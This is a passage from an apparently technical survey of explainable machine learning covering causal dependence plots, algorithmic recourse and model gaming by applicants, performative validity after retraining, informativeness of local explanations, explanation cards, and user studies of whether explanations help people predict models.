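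1. Set the attribute to the grid value.
2. Use the causal model to work out what this case's other attributes would become.
3. Run the prediction model on the result.

The second step should preserve what is particular to the person. Suppose the causal model is savings = 0.5·income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects someone's savings. The applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1, so her u is 1 − 0.5·4 = −1, meaning she saves less than most people with her income. If her income were 5 and u stayed the same, her savings would be 0.5·5 − 1 = 1.5, as in the table. Researchers call these steps *abduction* (finding u), *action* (changing income) and *prediction* (calculating the new savings).

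Different plots result from letting different attributes respond:

| Plot | What happens to the other attributes | Slope for income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total dependence | they respond as the causal model says | 3.5 |
| Natural direct dependence | each case keeps its own values | 2 |
| Partially controlled dependence | the analyst sets some to chosen constants and lets the rest respond | 2, with savings set to any constant |
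| Natural indirect dependence | they respond, but the model receives the old income | 1.5 |

The natural direct and partially controlled slopes are equal here because the score has no interactions. If the score were income times savings, the natural direct slope for our applicant would be 1, her own savings. The partially controlled slope, with savings set to 10 for everyone, would be 10.

Loftus and colleagues prove that natural direct dependence is the same as the ordinary response curves and their average, partial dependence. After the attribute changes, anything it affects is returned to its observed value, so only the attribute differs from the original case. The two plots have to use the same cases and grid. If the causal model involves random draws, they agree only on average.

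This holds for any prediction model and any causal diagram, but only for effects on the *score*. For effects on the real outcome, we still need the back-door condition and a good model.

The theorem also explains why drawing a response curve requires no causal knowledge, because every attribute that might have responded is reset to its original value. For total dependence, we need to know how the changed attribute affects the other inputs, but not what causes the outcome. For partially controlled dependence, we need to know only how it affects the attributes that remain free to respond. Estimating a total effect on repayment itself would also require knowing that there is no unrecorded common cause.

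In one simulation, higher parental income sharply increases school funding, which raises graduates' salaries. If funding stays the same, however, higher parental income lowers salaries somewhat. A random forest trained on these data gave a partial dependence curve that rises weakly with parental income. The curve understates the total effect and has the wrong sign for the direct effect, which is negative. The wrong sign is probably because funding follows parental income closely in the simulation, so changing one while holding the other fixed creates combinations outside the training data.

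The direction can also reverse in real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from measurements of others. As they increased the level of a protein called PKA, the prediction fell according to partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP, but rose in the total dependence plot, which used a causal diagram from earlier biological research.

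The method can vary an attribute that the trained model doesn't receive. A regulator could change sex in the causal model, update occupation and income to reflect the change, and run a lender's model on the results. This is useful for auditing a model that doesn't use sex directly but could reconstruct it from other attributes.

All of this depends on the causal model being right. Loftus and colleagues show that a wrong one produces misleading plots even when the prediction model is good, and *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the right one can be hard to identify in practice. One remedy is to draw the plot for several plausible causal models. With data on breast tumours, an algorithm for finding causal diagrams couldn't determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the other way round. The total dependence plot for cell shape changed noticeably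 with the assumed direction, so an analyst should report the range of plots.

### Recourse as an action

The same idea changes the search for advice. As Barocas and colleagues pointed out, one action can change several attributes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), build this into the search by looking for the cheapest action a that solves

minimise cost(a, x), subject to f(x_a) ≥ t.

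Here t is the threshold, and x_a is the person's full set of attributes after the action, calculated by abduction, action and prediction.

Our applicant needs 3 more points. Suppose effort is measured by the amount changed. A counterfactual search treats attributes as independent, so it compares 3/2 = 1.5 units of income with 3/3 = 1 unit of savings and recommends savings. The causal version includes the effect of income on savings, so a raise of 3/3.5, or about 0.86 units, is enough, and raising income takes less effort. Someone who followed the ordinary counterfactual would also succeed, but with more effort than necessary.

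In other cases the ordinary advice fails. Suppose the applicant rules out changing her savings directly, so the counterfactual search returns a raise of 1.5 units instead. If a higher income led people to save *less*, that raise would leave her below the threshold.

To calculate x_a exactly for one person, we need the full causal equations, and they must allow us to recover that person's u. If we estimate the equations from data, we usually have to assume there are no unrecorded common causes, an assumption that *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes as unrealistic in some settings.

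### Acceptance without improvement

Causal recourse, as Karimi and colleagues define it, is still meant to obtain a favorable decision from the model. An attribute can help predict an outcome without causing it, and changing such an attribute affects the model's score but not the outcome.

Sometimes the outcome a model predicts causes the attribute it uses as input. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, a teacher estimates how many hours students studied from their grades. Giving a student a few extra points raises the estimate without changing how long the student studied. In other cases, the attribute and the outcome share a cause. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) describe an insurer whose model gives minivans a lower risk because defensive drivers tend to buy them. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets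 a cheaper policy but still drives recklessly.

The same three researchers develop a remedy in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022). Their main example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid. Someone with a cough could take cough drops, get a lower predicted risk and walk in just as infectious. One of their data sets is based on a real online risk calculator that was used to decide whether people needed a test certificate to enter a hospital. Changing the symptoms entered in such a calculator shows a visitor how the estimate depends on them, but taking a pill to bring down a fever doesn't remove the infection.

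Their method replaces the condition on the model's decision with one on the outcome:

minimise cost(a, x), subject to P(Y = 1 after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ γ.

Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as being free of infection or able to do a job, and γ is the minimum probability we want it to have, say 95%. Only acting on causes of the outcome can raise its probability, so the method might recommend a vaccination but never cough drops.

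One version of the method calculates the probability for the individual and needs the full causal equations. A second needs only the causal diagram, provided that all common causes are recorded. It estimates the effect for people who match the individual on the attributes that the action can't change. For vaccination, these could be people with the same postcode, but not necessarily the same symptoms, because vaccination affects symptoms.

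The person still needs the model to approve her, and a simple argument shows when it will. Suppose the model's scores are accurate probabilities, so that people who follow the advice get an average score of γ. Let η be the share of them who score above the threshold t. Those above it score at most 1, and the rest score at most t. So γ ≤ η + (1 − η)·t, which gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of them get approved.

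König and colleagues compared improvement-focused recourse with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse on four simulated data sets. In three of them, people could change the prediction with little effort and without improving the outcome, and the two older methods recommended changes that improved the outcome for almost nobody. For a model of programming skill, those methods recommended that everyone polish their GitHub profile, for instance by adding more *commits* (recorded code changes). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes much more effort. The simulations assume correct causal knowledge, and the researchers chose how much effort each change required, so the results don't show how often real advice has this problem.

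König and colleagues also argue that a lender has reason to want its advice to make applicants better borrowers. If the advice doesn't, a lender that promises to approve anyone who follows it has promised to make bad loans. If the lender makes no promise, applicants may go to a lot of trouble for nothing.

Lenders may still have reason to tell some people about changes that would affect only the model's output. If a Covid model gives people a higher risk because of their country of origin, advice on how to lower their actual risk would never mention their origin. König and colleagues therefore want people who contest a decision to get other explanations as well. They add that gaming a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable.

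### When many people follow the advice

Banks and employers periodically retrain their models, and the new training data include people who acted on advice based on the old model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the new model will still accept those people. In its example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs with a model that has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or an active GitHub account. If the company advises rejected applicants to make more commits, many will use tools that generate commits automatically. Commits then no longer indicate skill, so the retrained model gives them no weight and the company rejects the same people again.

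König and colleagues prove that the best possible new model gives the same scores as the old one to people the old model would accept, provided that knowing whether someone followed advice doesn't help predict their outcome once their current attributes are known. Advice to make more GitHub commits doesn't meet this condition, because someone who made 500 commits on advice is less likely to be a good programmer than someone who made 500 unprompted.

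Even advice to change a real cause of being qualified can leave most of the people who follow it unqualified. In one of the paper's examples, half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified. The model accepts everyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%, so it accepts people with degrees. Among people without one, exactly those active on GitHub are qualified, and the model rejects the inactive ones. The recommended change for them is to get a degree, which would get them accepted. A degree does improve their chance of being qualified, but they were weaker candidates to begin with, and only 18% of them become qualified.

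Now suppose the company retrains on 1,000 records, 800 from the original population and 200 from people who followed the advice:

| | With a degree | Qualified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original applicants | 400 | 220 |
| People who followed the advice | 200 | 36 |
| Total | 600 | 256 (43%) |

In this example, everyone with a degree is also active on GitHub, so the model can't distinguish the two groups. It assigns everyone in them a 43% chance of being qualified and rejects them all, including people who had a degree from the start.

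The advice in this example gave the individuals who got it only an 18% chance of qualifying. The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would not recommend the degree to them if γ were above 18%. The version that uses only the diagram could recommend it, because it would estimate their chance at 55%, the average for everyone. König and colleagues also identify conditions under which advice to change the causes of an outcome stays valid. One is that the unrecorded influences on the outcome are drawn afresh each time, as when a patient's mood depends on the day's weather.

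In one set of simulations, the retrained model accepted far fewer of the people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. With a causal model fitted to real data on college grades, acceptance dropped by nearly 80%. Acceptance didn't change in any setting for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The simulations treated effects of the outcome as easier to change than its causes, so the older methods always recommended changing effects. The drop shows how badly such advice can fail, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is. The simulated applicants also followed the advice exactly, which real ones may not.

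Good advice can also fail without retraining. The threshold may rise if it controls access to something scarce, as König and colleagues pointed out in 2021. If 200 applicants all improve, a college with 100 places still can't admit them all.

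## How much an explanation reveals about a complex model

People use the explanation of one prediction to guess others. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her with an income of £45,000 will probably assume that £46,000 would also be enough, and that a colleague with a similar record would be approved at the same income. These guesses are safe only if the explanation limits what the model can predict in other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out when it does.

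### Which models are still possible

The applicant doesn't know f, but she may know something about it, for instance that it is a decision tree with at most three levels of splits. She can start with the set of all functions that fit what she knows. Her score rules out every function that would have given her a different score. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have come with a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if this last step makes the set less complex.

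An explanation can rule out some functions the model might be and still be useless, so simply counting those functions doesn't measure how much it reveals. For example, the slope of a decision tree is zero nearly everywhere. Learning that it is zero at a person's values rules out only the trees with a split exactly there, and the remaining trees can do just as many different things as before. Some explanations rule out nothing, such as one that repeats the model's score or one that a bank made up without looking at the model.

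The measure of complexity is *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well a set of functions can match random labels:

1. Draw n cases at random.
2. Toss a coin for each case and label it +1 or −1.
3. Find the function in the set whose scores match the labels best, where the match is the average of label times score.
4. Repeat with new cases and new tosses, and average the results.

When scores lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its scores don't depend on the coin tosses.

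How much an explanation reveals about a model f depends on what the recipient already knows. If she knows that f is linear, her score and the slopes determine f completely. If she already knew the slopes, she learns nothing from them.

### Results for the common methods

Günther and colleagues also study explanations called *anchors*. An anchor is a rule such as "income below £30,000 and no savings", and its *precision* is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the case being explained.

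| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slopes at the case | any differentiable function | the slopes have a limit and change slowly |
| SHAP contributions | a decision tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
| Anchor, precision 100% | – | always, even for trees of any depth |
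| Some case with a different decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the depth has a known limit |
| The closest case with a different decision | – | always, even for these large sets |

A short calculation explains most of the table. If the model approves scores above 0 and we know only that f is continuous, the complexity is 1. Now suppose an explanation guarantees that the model declines every case in a region containing a share p of the population. For a random case in this region with the label +1, the best possible match is then 0 instead of 1. Such cases make up a share p/2 of all cases, so the complexity drops to 1 − p/2, or 0.9 for a region with 20% of the population. But if the explanation fixes the decision for only one altered case, the complexity stays at 1, because random cases will practically never coincide with that case.

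An ordinary counterfactual is a single altered case. If the search also proves that no closer case gets a different decision, it guarantees the model's decision for a whole region around the original case. For example, the closest approved case to case A is just over 1 away, so the model must decline everything within a distance of 1 of case A. The integer programming methods described earlier give this guarantee, but gradient and genetic search do not. Günther and colleagues write that no practical method does.

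Slopes describe a model only at one point, and they can change sharply right beside it. Limiting how fast the slopes change prevents this, but limiting only their size does not. If f has slope 5 at an input and the slope changes by at most 2 per unit, a step of 0.1 changes the score by 0.5, with an error of at most ½ · 2 · 0.1² = 0.01.

SHAP's failure is more surprising because SHAP uses predictions from across the population. The marginal contributions depend on the average prediction and on cases that share at least one exact value with the explained case. A deep tree can give each of the n random cases its own tiny leaf, avoid all those shared values, and use the rest of the space to set the average. It can therefore match any labels and still produce the required contributions. A tree of depth 3 has only eight leaves, and if all of them are needed to match the labels, none are left to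 adjust the average.

The paper was originally titled *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, but the last row of the table contradicts that claim. The new title fits the results better.

These theorems assume that explanations are calculated exactly. *The Query Channel* (2026) adds a limit for methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, which query the model with some attributes hidden and observe the output. Each query yields limited information, so these methods can fail to recover a simple explanation even if one exists.

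### Useful but "uninformative"

To calculate the complexity, we choose the function after drawing the cases, so it can be wrong about exactly those cases. But a bank chooses its model before the next applicant arrives. If an anchor has a precision of 99%, predicting "declined" for a random applicant who satisfies its rule will be right 99% of the time. Even so, the definition counts this anchor as uninformative when the model can be a tree of any depth.

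SHAP contributions can help with other cases in the same way. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an applicant scores 0.3, and her contributions add up to 0.28. The average score is then 0.02, so at most 4% of applicants can score 0.5 or more. Günther and colleagues conclude that people "cannot deduce any tangible information" from explanations without further guarantees, but this goes beyond what they prove.

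A fact about a single altered case can also be all that someone needs, as when an applicant corrects a mistake in her record.

The definition is too lenient in another respect, because it counts any reduction in complexity, however small. An explanation whose guarantee covers only one applicant in a million would still count as informative. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and leave measuring the amount of information to future work. The theorems are most convincing as a warning against applying an explanation to other cases without knowing which cases it covers.

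### Explanation cards

In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues propose that providers supply this missing information on an *explanation card*, a short text that accompanies the explanation. Their example is a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank declines her and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She is probably making three assumptions:

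1. **Monotonicity.** A balance above $14,000 would also get her the loan.
2. **Stability of the counterfactual.** The advice will still work when she is two years older and some of her other attributes have changed.
3. **Stability around the input.** The same change would work for similar applicants.

The second assumption holds if the altered case lies in a box (a range for each attribute) where the model approves everyone. The third holds if the original case lies in a box where the model declines everyone but would approve each of them after the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that either box makes a counterfactual informative, even if f could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone doesn't make it informative, because it covers only a line of cases.

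On a loan card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. The advice holds for any larger deposit, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Changes to her housing or other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same decision and advice.

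A second card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25. The guarantee also covers longer hours, but not degrees above a master's. Few people would guess from the counterfactual that someone with a doctorate might get a different prediction.

These boxes are easy to find in a single decision tree, because each leaf is a box. The first box is the leaf that contains the altered case. For the second, we shift that leaf back by the recommended change and take its overlap with the applicant's own leaf. Applicants need cards most for models such as forests and neural networks, but cards are hardest to produce for these models because they have no such leaf to look up. Günther and colleagues calculated boxes only for single trees. In their illustration with a forest of 20 trees, the counterfactual had none of the three properties.

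The SHAP card is for a doctor and includes the plot with dotted lines described earlier. If every contribution stays nearly constant in a region, so does the prediction, because it is the sum of the baseline and the contributions. For example, if a patient scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the contributions can change by at most 0.2 in total, every score in the region lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Günther and colleagues prove that such a limit makes SHAP informative. With a limit of 0.6, the explanation would still count as informative, though the scores could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

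The proof requires the limit to hold for every possible case in the region, but the card is based on 50 patients. The region is also wide. In the published example, the "similar" patients are men aged 29 to 62. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies comply with the AI Act, including Article 86, but they haven't yet tested whether people who read a card make fewer mistakes.

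### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer measure how much explanations reveal about models that people actually train. If explanations describe how a model uses its attributes, it should be possible to reconstruct its predictions from them. The test works like this:

1. Turn the explanations into one curve per attribute. Partial dependence and ALE already are curves. For SHAP, sort many cases into 20 bins by the attribute's value, average the contributions in each bin and join the averages with straight lines. For LIME, first multiply each coefficient by the distance of the value from its mean.
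2. For a new case, read off the height of each curve at the case's value and add up the heights, plus a constant.
3. Compare the sums with the model's real predictions on held-out cases.

They did this for 13 real data sets and four families of models: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. An R² of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

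| Method | R² | R² with rescaled curves | R² with shuffled curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The last column is a control in which shuffling the heights along each curve destroys the link between values and effects. The reconstruction then becomes worse than guessing the average. In the middle column, each curve is multiplied by a number fitted to the model's predictions. This shrinks SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of that lead came from the scale of the curves rather than their shape. LIME improves the most because its curves are much too flat.

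SHAP's lead also depends on the data. In five simulations with independent attributes, it scored slightly below partial dependence every time, by 0.005 on average, which is consistent with Selbæk and Hammer's proof about independent attributes. When they simulated attributes with a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence still reproduced the tree ensembles well, with an R² of about 0.9, but its R² was only 0.54 for neural networks and 0.62 for support vector machines. They suspect that the smooth models' predictions away from the data distort the curves, but they didn't test this. They also left out a real data set on which partial dependence failed badly for one model, so the table somewhat overstates its average.

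A sum of separate curves, one for each input, cannot reproduce an interaction between inputs. In the small model, the curves for x2 and x3 are flat under both partial dependence and SHAP, so the reconstruction is just 0.2·x1, with an R² of 0.0016. It gives Case A a score of 0 instead of −2, although Case A's own SHAP contributions add up to −2. *The Query Channel* cites Rao's more general result that any explanation much simpler than the model must get some predictions noticeably wrong.

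This loss was modest for the models in the study. Selbæk and Hammer also tested how well the reconstructions predicted real outcomes, measured by the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. The original models reached 0.917 and the SHAP reconstruction 0.895, which they see as support for combining complex models with explanations. But an additive model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900, and its curves describe it exactly, so someone who plans to look only at separate curves might as well use that model.

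Selbæk and Hammer also used damaged explanations to test other measures of quality. Their own test rated the intact explanation better 96.7% of the time, about as often as the best existing measure did. Two measures that give better ratings to explanations concentrated on a few attributes rated the damaged version better about two thirds of the time.

### Why the reconstruction works despite the theorems

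One SHAP explanation gives a single point on each attribute's curve, while explanations of hundreds of cases trace out the whole curve. This partly explains why the reconstructions do so well despite the discouraging theorems. It can't be the whole reason, though. Günther and colleagues point out that their negative results hold for any number of explanations, since a deep enough tree can agree with all of them and still predict anything for the inputs in between.

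The reconstruction fills these gaps by joining points with lines, on the assumption that the contribution of age at 41 is close to those at 40 and 42. The theorems allow functions that violate this assumption everywhere, but the trained models mostly didn't. The test also averages over many cases, so some of them can have large errors even when R² is 0.8. An applicant can't tell from her own explanation whether she is one of those cases, but the bank can check because it has the model and the data. It could also publish the R² alongside its plots.

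The discussion so far assumes an honest provider, but a dishonest one could issue misleading explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions and explanations users would have to pool to check them.

### Equally accurate models

Even a perfect explanation describes only one model, and another model might predict just as well but respond differently to the same change. Researchers call the set of nearly best models for a task the *Rashomon set*. *VAR* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman and notes that models in the set can differ in structure, predictions and the importance they give to each attribute.

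The functions x1·x2, x1² and x2² are an extreme example, because they are indistinguishable on data where x1 always equals x2. At x1 = x2 = 1, they all return 1. If x1 alone increases to 2, they return 2, 4 and 1, respectively.

This matters for the data question, and for an applicant who needs advice that still holds after the model is retrained. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) therefore draws the partial dependence curve of every model in the set. Where the curves diverge, the data don't determine the effect. The model question isn't affected, since the bank uses one particular model and can run it.

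Explanations of different good models sometimes agree. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) pools the curves of many good models of buildings' energy efficiency, and 90% of the best model's curve for the effect of surface area lies within the confidence band for the whole set.

*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* treats such agreement between models as strong evidence that an effect belongs to the underlying phenomenon. This overstates the evidence if the models make the same mistake, as when two quite different pneumonia models learned the same misleading asthma pattern. Models of the same type may also extrapolate in the same way, so comparing several types is better.

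### The same outputs from a different mechanism

Two models can also give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. One program for the small model might check x3 first and then choose between the two formulas. Another might always calculate 5·x2, reverse its sign if x3 is negative, and add 0.2·x1. Every response curve, SHAP contribution and counterfactual would be the same for both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what steps the model takes, though an applicant has no reason to care which program the bank runs.

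It is normal for neural networks with different internals to produce the same outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) explains that we can rearrange the neurons in a network, along with their connections, without changing its outputs. Networks that behave the same can also differ in more than the arrangement of their neurons. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a network of four noisy units that feed signals back to one another with a chain that only passes signals forward. At a particular delay, both respond to inputs in exactly the same way, so no number of trials that record only inputs and outputs at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

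Even full access to a model's internals doesn't always show which explanation of its behaviour is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With that access, the researchers found incompatible accounts of how the network works that all passed the same tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where different parts of the network can do the same job interchangeably. Someone who finds one part that reproduces a behaviour therefore can't assume it is the only one.

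## Whether explanations help people predict the model

Selbæk and Hammer could rebuild models because their software read hundreds of explanations, stored every curve exactly and added up the heights. A person usually sees a few explanations, forgets some of what she read and does the sums in her head. Explanations can therefore contain enough information to predict a model without enabling anyone to predict it. Researchers have to test people to find out whether they can use the explanations to predict the model.

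### Forward and counterfactual tests

*Simulatability* is how well someone who has seen explanations of a model can predict its output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim and distinguishes two tests. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output for a case. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output after a stated change to the case. In some studies, people instead try to change the case so that the model's decision flips.

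Someone who has the small model's two formulas can pass both tests. She can work out that a new case with x1 = 0, x2 = 0.6 and x3 = −0.2 scores −3, and that the model would approve Case A if its x2 rose to 0.2. Case A's SHAP contributions of 0, −1 and −1 alone aren't enough to work out either answer.

Many studies measure something else, such as whether people like an explanation, trust the model, or get the right answer about the world. Good results on these measures don't always go with simulatability. A doctor who knows that the pneumonia model gives asthma patients a low risk can predict its output for them, but shouldn't trust it for the same reason. Another doctor could forecast patients' outcomes fairly accurately by copying the model's output without knowing how it works.

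Even when a test asks people to predict the model's output, they can score well without understanding the model. If they see the SHAP contributions and the baseline for the case they have to predict, they only need to add them up. They can also ignore the model and answer with what they think is true. If a model is right 83% of the time, someone who knows all the true answers will match its output 83% of the time.

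### Before and after seeing explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an early controlled comparison that avoids both problems. They trained one neural network to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and another to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

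In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's prediction for it and an altered copy of the case. They predicted the model's output for the copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, and half of the alterations changed its output.

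The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with both tests combined. Before seeing explanations, the students were right 70.7% of the time on the census data and 62.7% on the reviews.

| Explanation | Census data | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| A series of edits that flips the decision | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| The most similar typical case | +1.7 | +3.7 |
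| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME on the census data had a clear effect, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal combined the two data sets and separated the two tests, similar cases improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points but didn't improve forward ones. Of these 20 comparisons in total, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. No group took the tests twice without explanations, so practice could account for part of the gains. It can't have mattered much, though, because most groups barely improved.

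One example shows how an explanation can fail. The model rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor for this prediction was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" in place of that word, so the anchor no longer applied and students had to guess. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings, although they didn't clearly help. On the census data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. A small positive relationship is possible, but Hase and Bansal found no good evidence that people can tell which explanations help them.

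### Estimating house prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations on 236 people recruited online. A random forest predicted the prices of Dutch houses from ten attributes, such as living area and year of construction. One group of participants saw only its predictions. The others also saw SHAP importance scores, a *point* counterfactual (one altered house that the model would value at €50,000 less) or an *interval* counterfactual, which gives a range for each attribute, much like the boxes on an explanation card. Everyone went through three stages:

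| Information about each house | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| attributes, prediction and explanation | estimate the true price | smaller errors with intervals than without explanations |
| attributes only | estimate the true price and the model's prediction | no significant difference between groups |
| attributes only | choose whether to make the estimate or leave it to the model | people who had seen intervals chose the model more often |

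Röber and colleagues count the first result as better understanding of the model. But people could see the model's prediction, and the forest accounted for 77% of the variation in prices, so they could do well by copying the prediction. The interval group also relied on the model more in the last stage, and may simply have stayed closer to its predictions in the first. The middle stage included a real forward test, with feedback after every house, and no type of explanation made a detectable difference there. Röber and colleagues acknowledge "limited transfer of understanding".

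Their data don't establish their further claim that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations, because the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Compared with no explanation, intervals reduced the error in price estimates by about 0.16 standard deviations, which was significant at the 5% level. Point counterfactuals reduced it by about 0.12, which narrowly missed significance.

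Relying more on the model was reasonable in this study, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The effect on reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten attributes, and every group then left most of the estimates to the model.

### Rules or weights

People can learn a model's general behaviour from a list of weights or from a decision tree. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared the two with 340 participants, after excluding 300 others who failed a comprehension check. One neural network classified wines by quality and another sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous, each from six attributes. The explanations were simpler models trained to imitate these networks. One group saw a linear formula, another saw a tree, and a third saw a mixture of the two.

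Each participant made 40 forward predictions, some with the explanation visible and the rest from memory. With the tree visible, people were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time for both. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights visible. They were more accurate than the tree group on wine from memory (72.3% against 63.9%), but less accurate on mushrooms with the explanation visible (65.6% against 78.7%). The researchers chose cases so that the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who applied it perfectly would have scored 90%.

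In another 40 trials, participants altered one attribute to try to flip the network's decision. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly.

In earlier interviews, 24 students described how they did this. One, who had to lower a mushroom's score by 290, divided that by height's weight of 90, got a little over 3, and considered reducing the height by 4. Students with a tree often moved an attribute just past one of its thresholds. Others repeated the change they had made last time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' computer simulation of the participants' reasoning suggests that people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials and that this was the least successful strategy.

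Careful participants could also fail, because the explanation described a tree that imitated the network. A wine that has just crossed the tree's threshold may not have crossed the network's. In the simulation, moving the wine further past the tree's threshold flipped the network's decision more often.

The study shows that whether rules or weights work better depends on the data. It doesn't show whether either works better than no explanation, because no group learned from the network's predictions alone.

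### Professional analysts

Banks and payment companies often show SHAP charts to the analysts who review suspicious cases. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, audited eight versions of SHAP, which differ mainly in how they fill in missing attributes. Thirty-seven analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, made 3,735 case reviews on financial, medical and other data. They saw the model's score, usually with a SHAP chart, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear.

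The table shows odds ratios for five of the eight versions. The ratios for correct decisions and confidence compare each version with showing no explanation, and the ratios for clarity compare it with the average version. A value of 1.58 means the odds were 58% higher.

| SHAP version | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual cases as the baseline | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
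| Average values as the baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Each missing attribute drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Zeros as the baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

No version reliably improved analysts' accuracy, not even the one they found clearest. The version they found most confusing didn't reduce it either. The first three versions clearly raised analysts' confidence. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

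Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the model's score got further from the truth. This could mean that analysts accepted bad scores, but the same cases may also be hard for people.

The audit did not test simulatability, because the analysts could see the model's score and had no reason to predict it. They might therefore have learned a lot about the model without making better decisions.

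### Trying out changes

A what-if tool lets people choose which inputs to change, instead of reading explanations that somebody else chose. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether this helps. They trained a linear model to sort graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes. They randomly assigned each of 199 people to one of five web pages and then gave them 12 questions. Some questions asked for the model's decision on a new applicant, and others asked which of several changes would help an applicant most.

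| Web page | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples with decisions | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples with a breakdown of the score | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable applicant | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable applicant with a breakdown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People who could adjust the applicant's attributes gave 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers and took a little over four minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report somewhat larger differences, about two answers and 4.75 minutes, apparently because their regression includes people who saw only a list of attributes in the static group. People with adjustable pages also rated their understanding of the model about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. None of the pages affected people's trust in the model.

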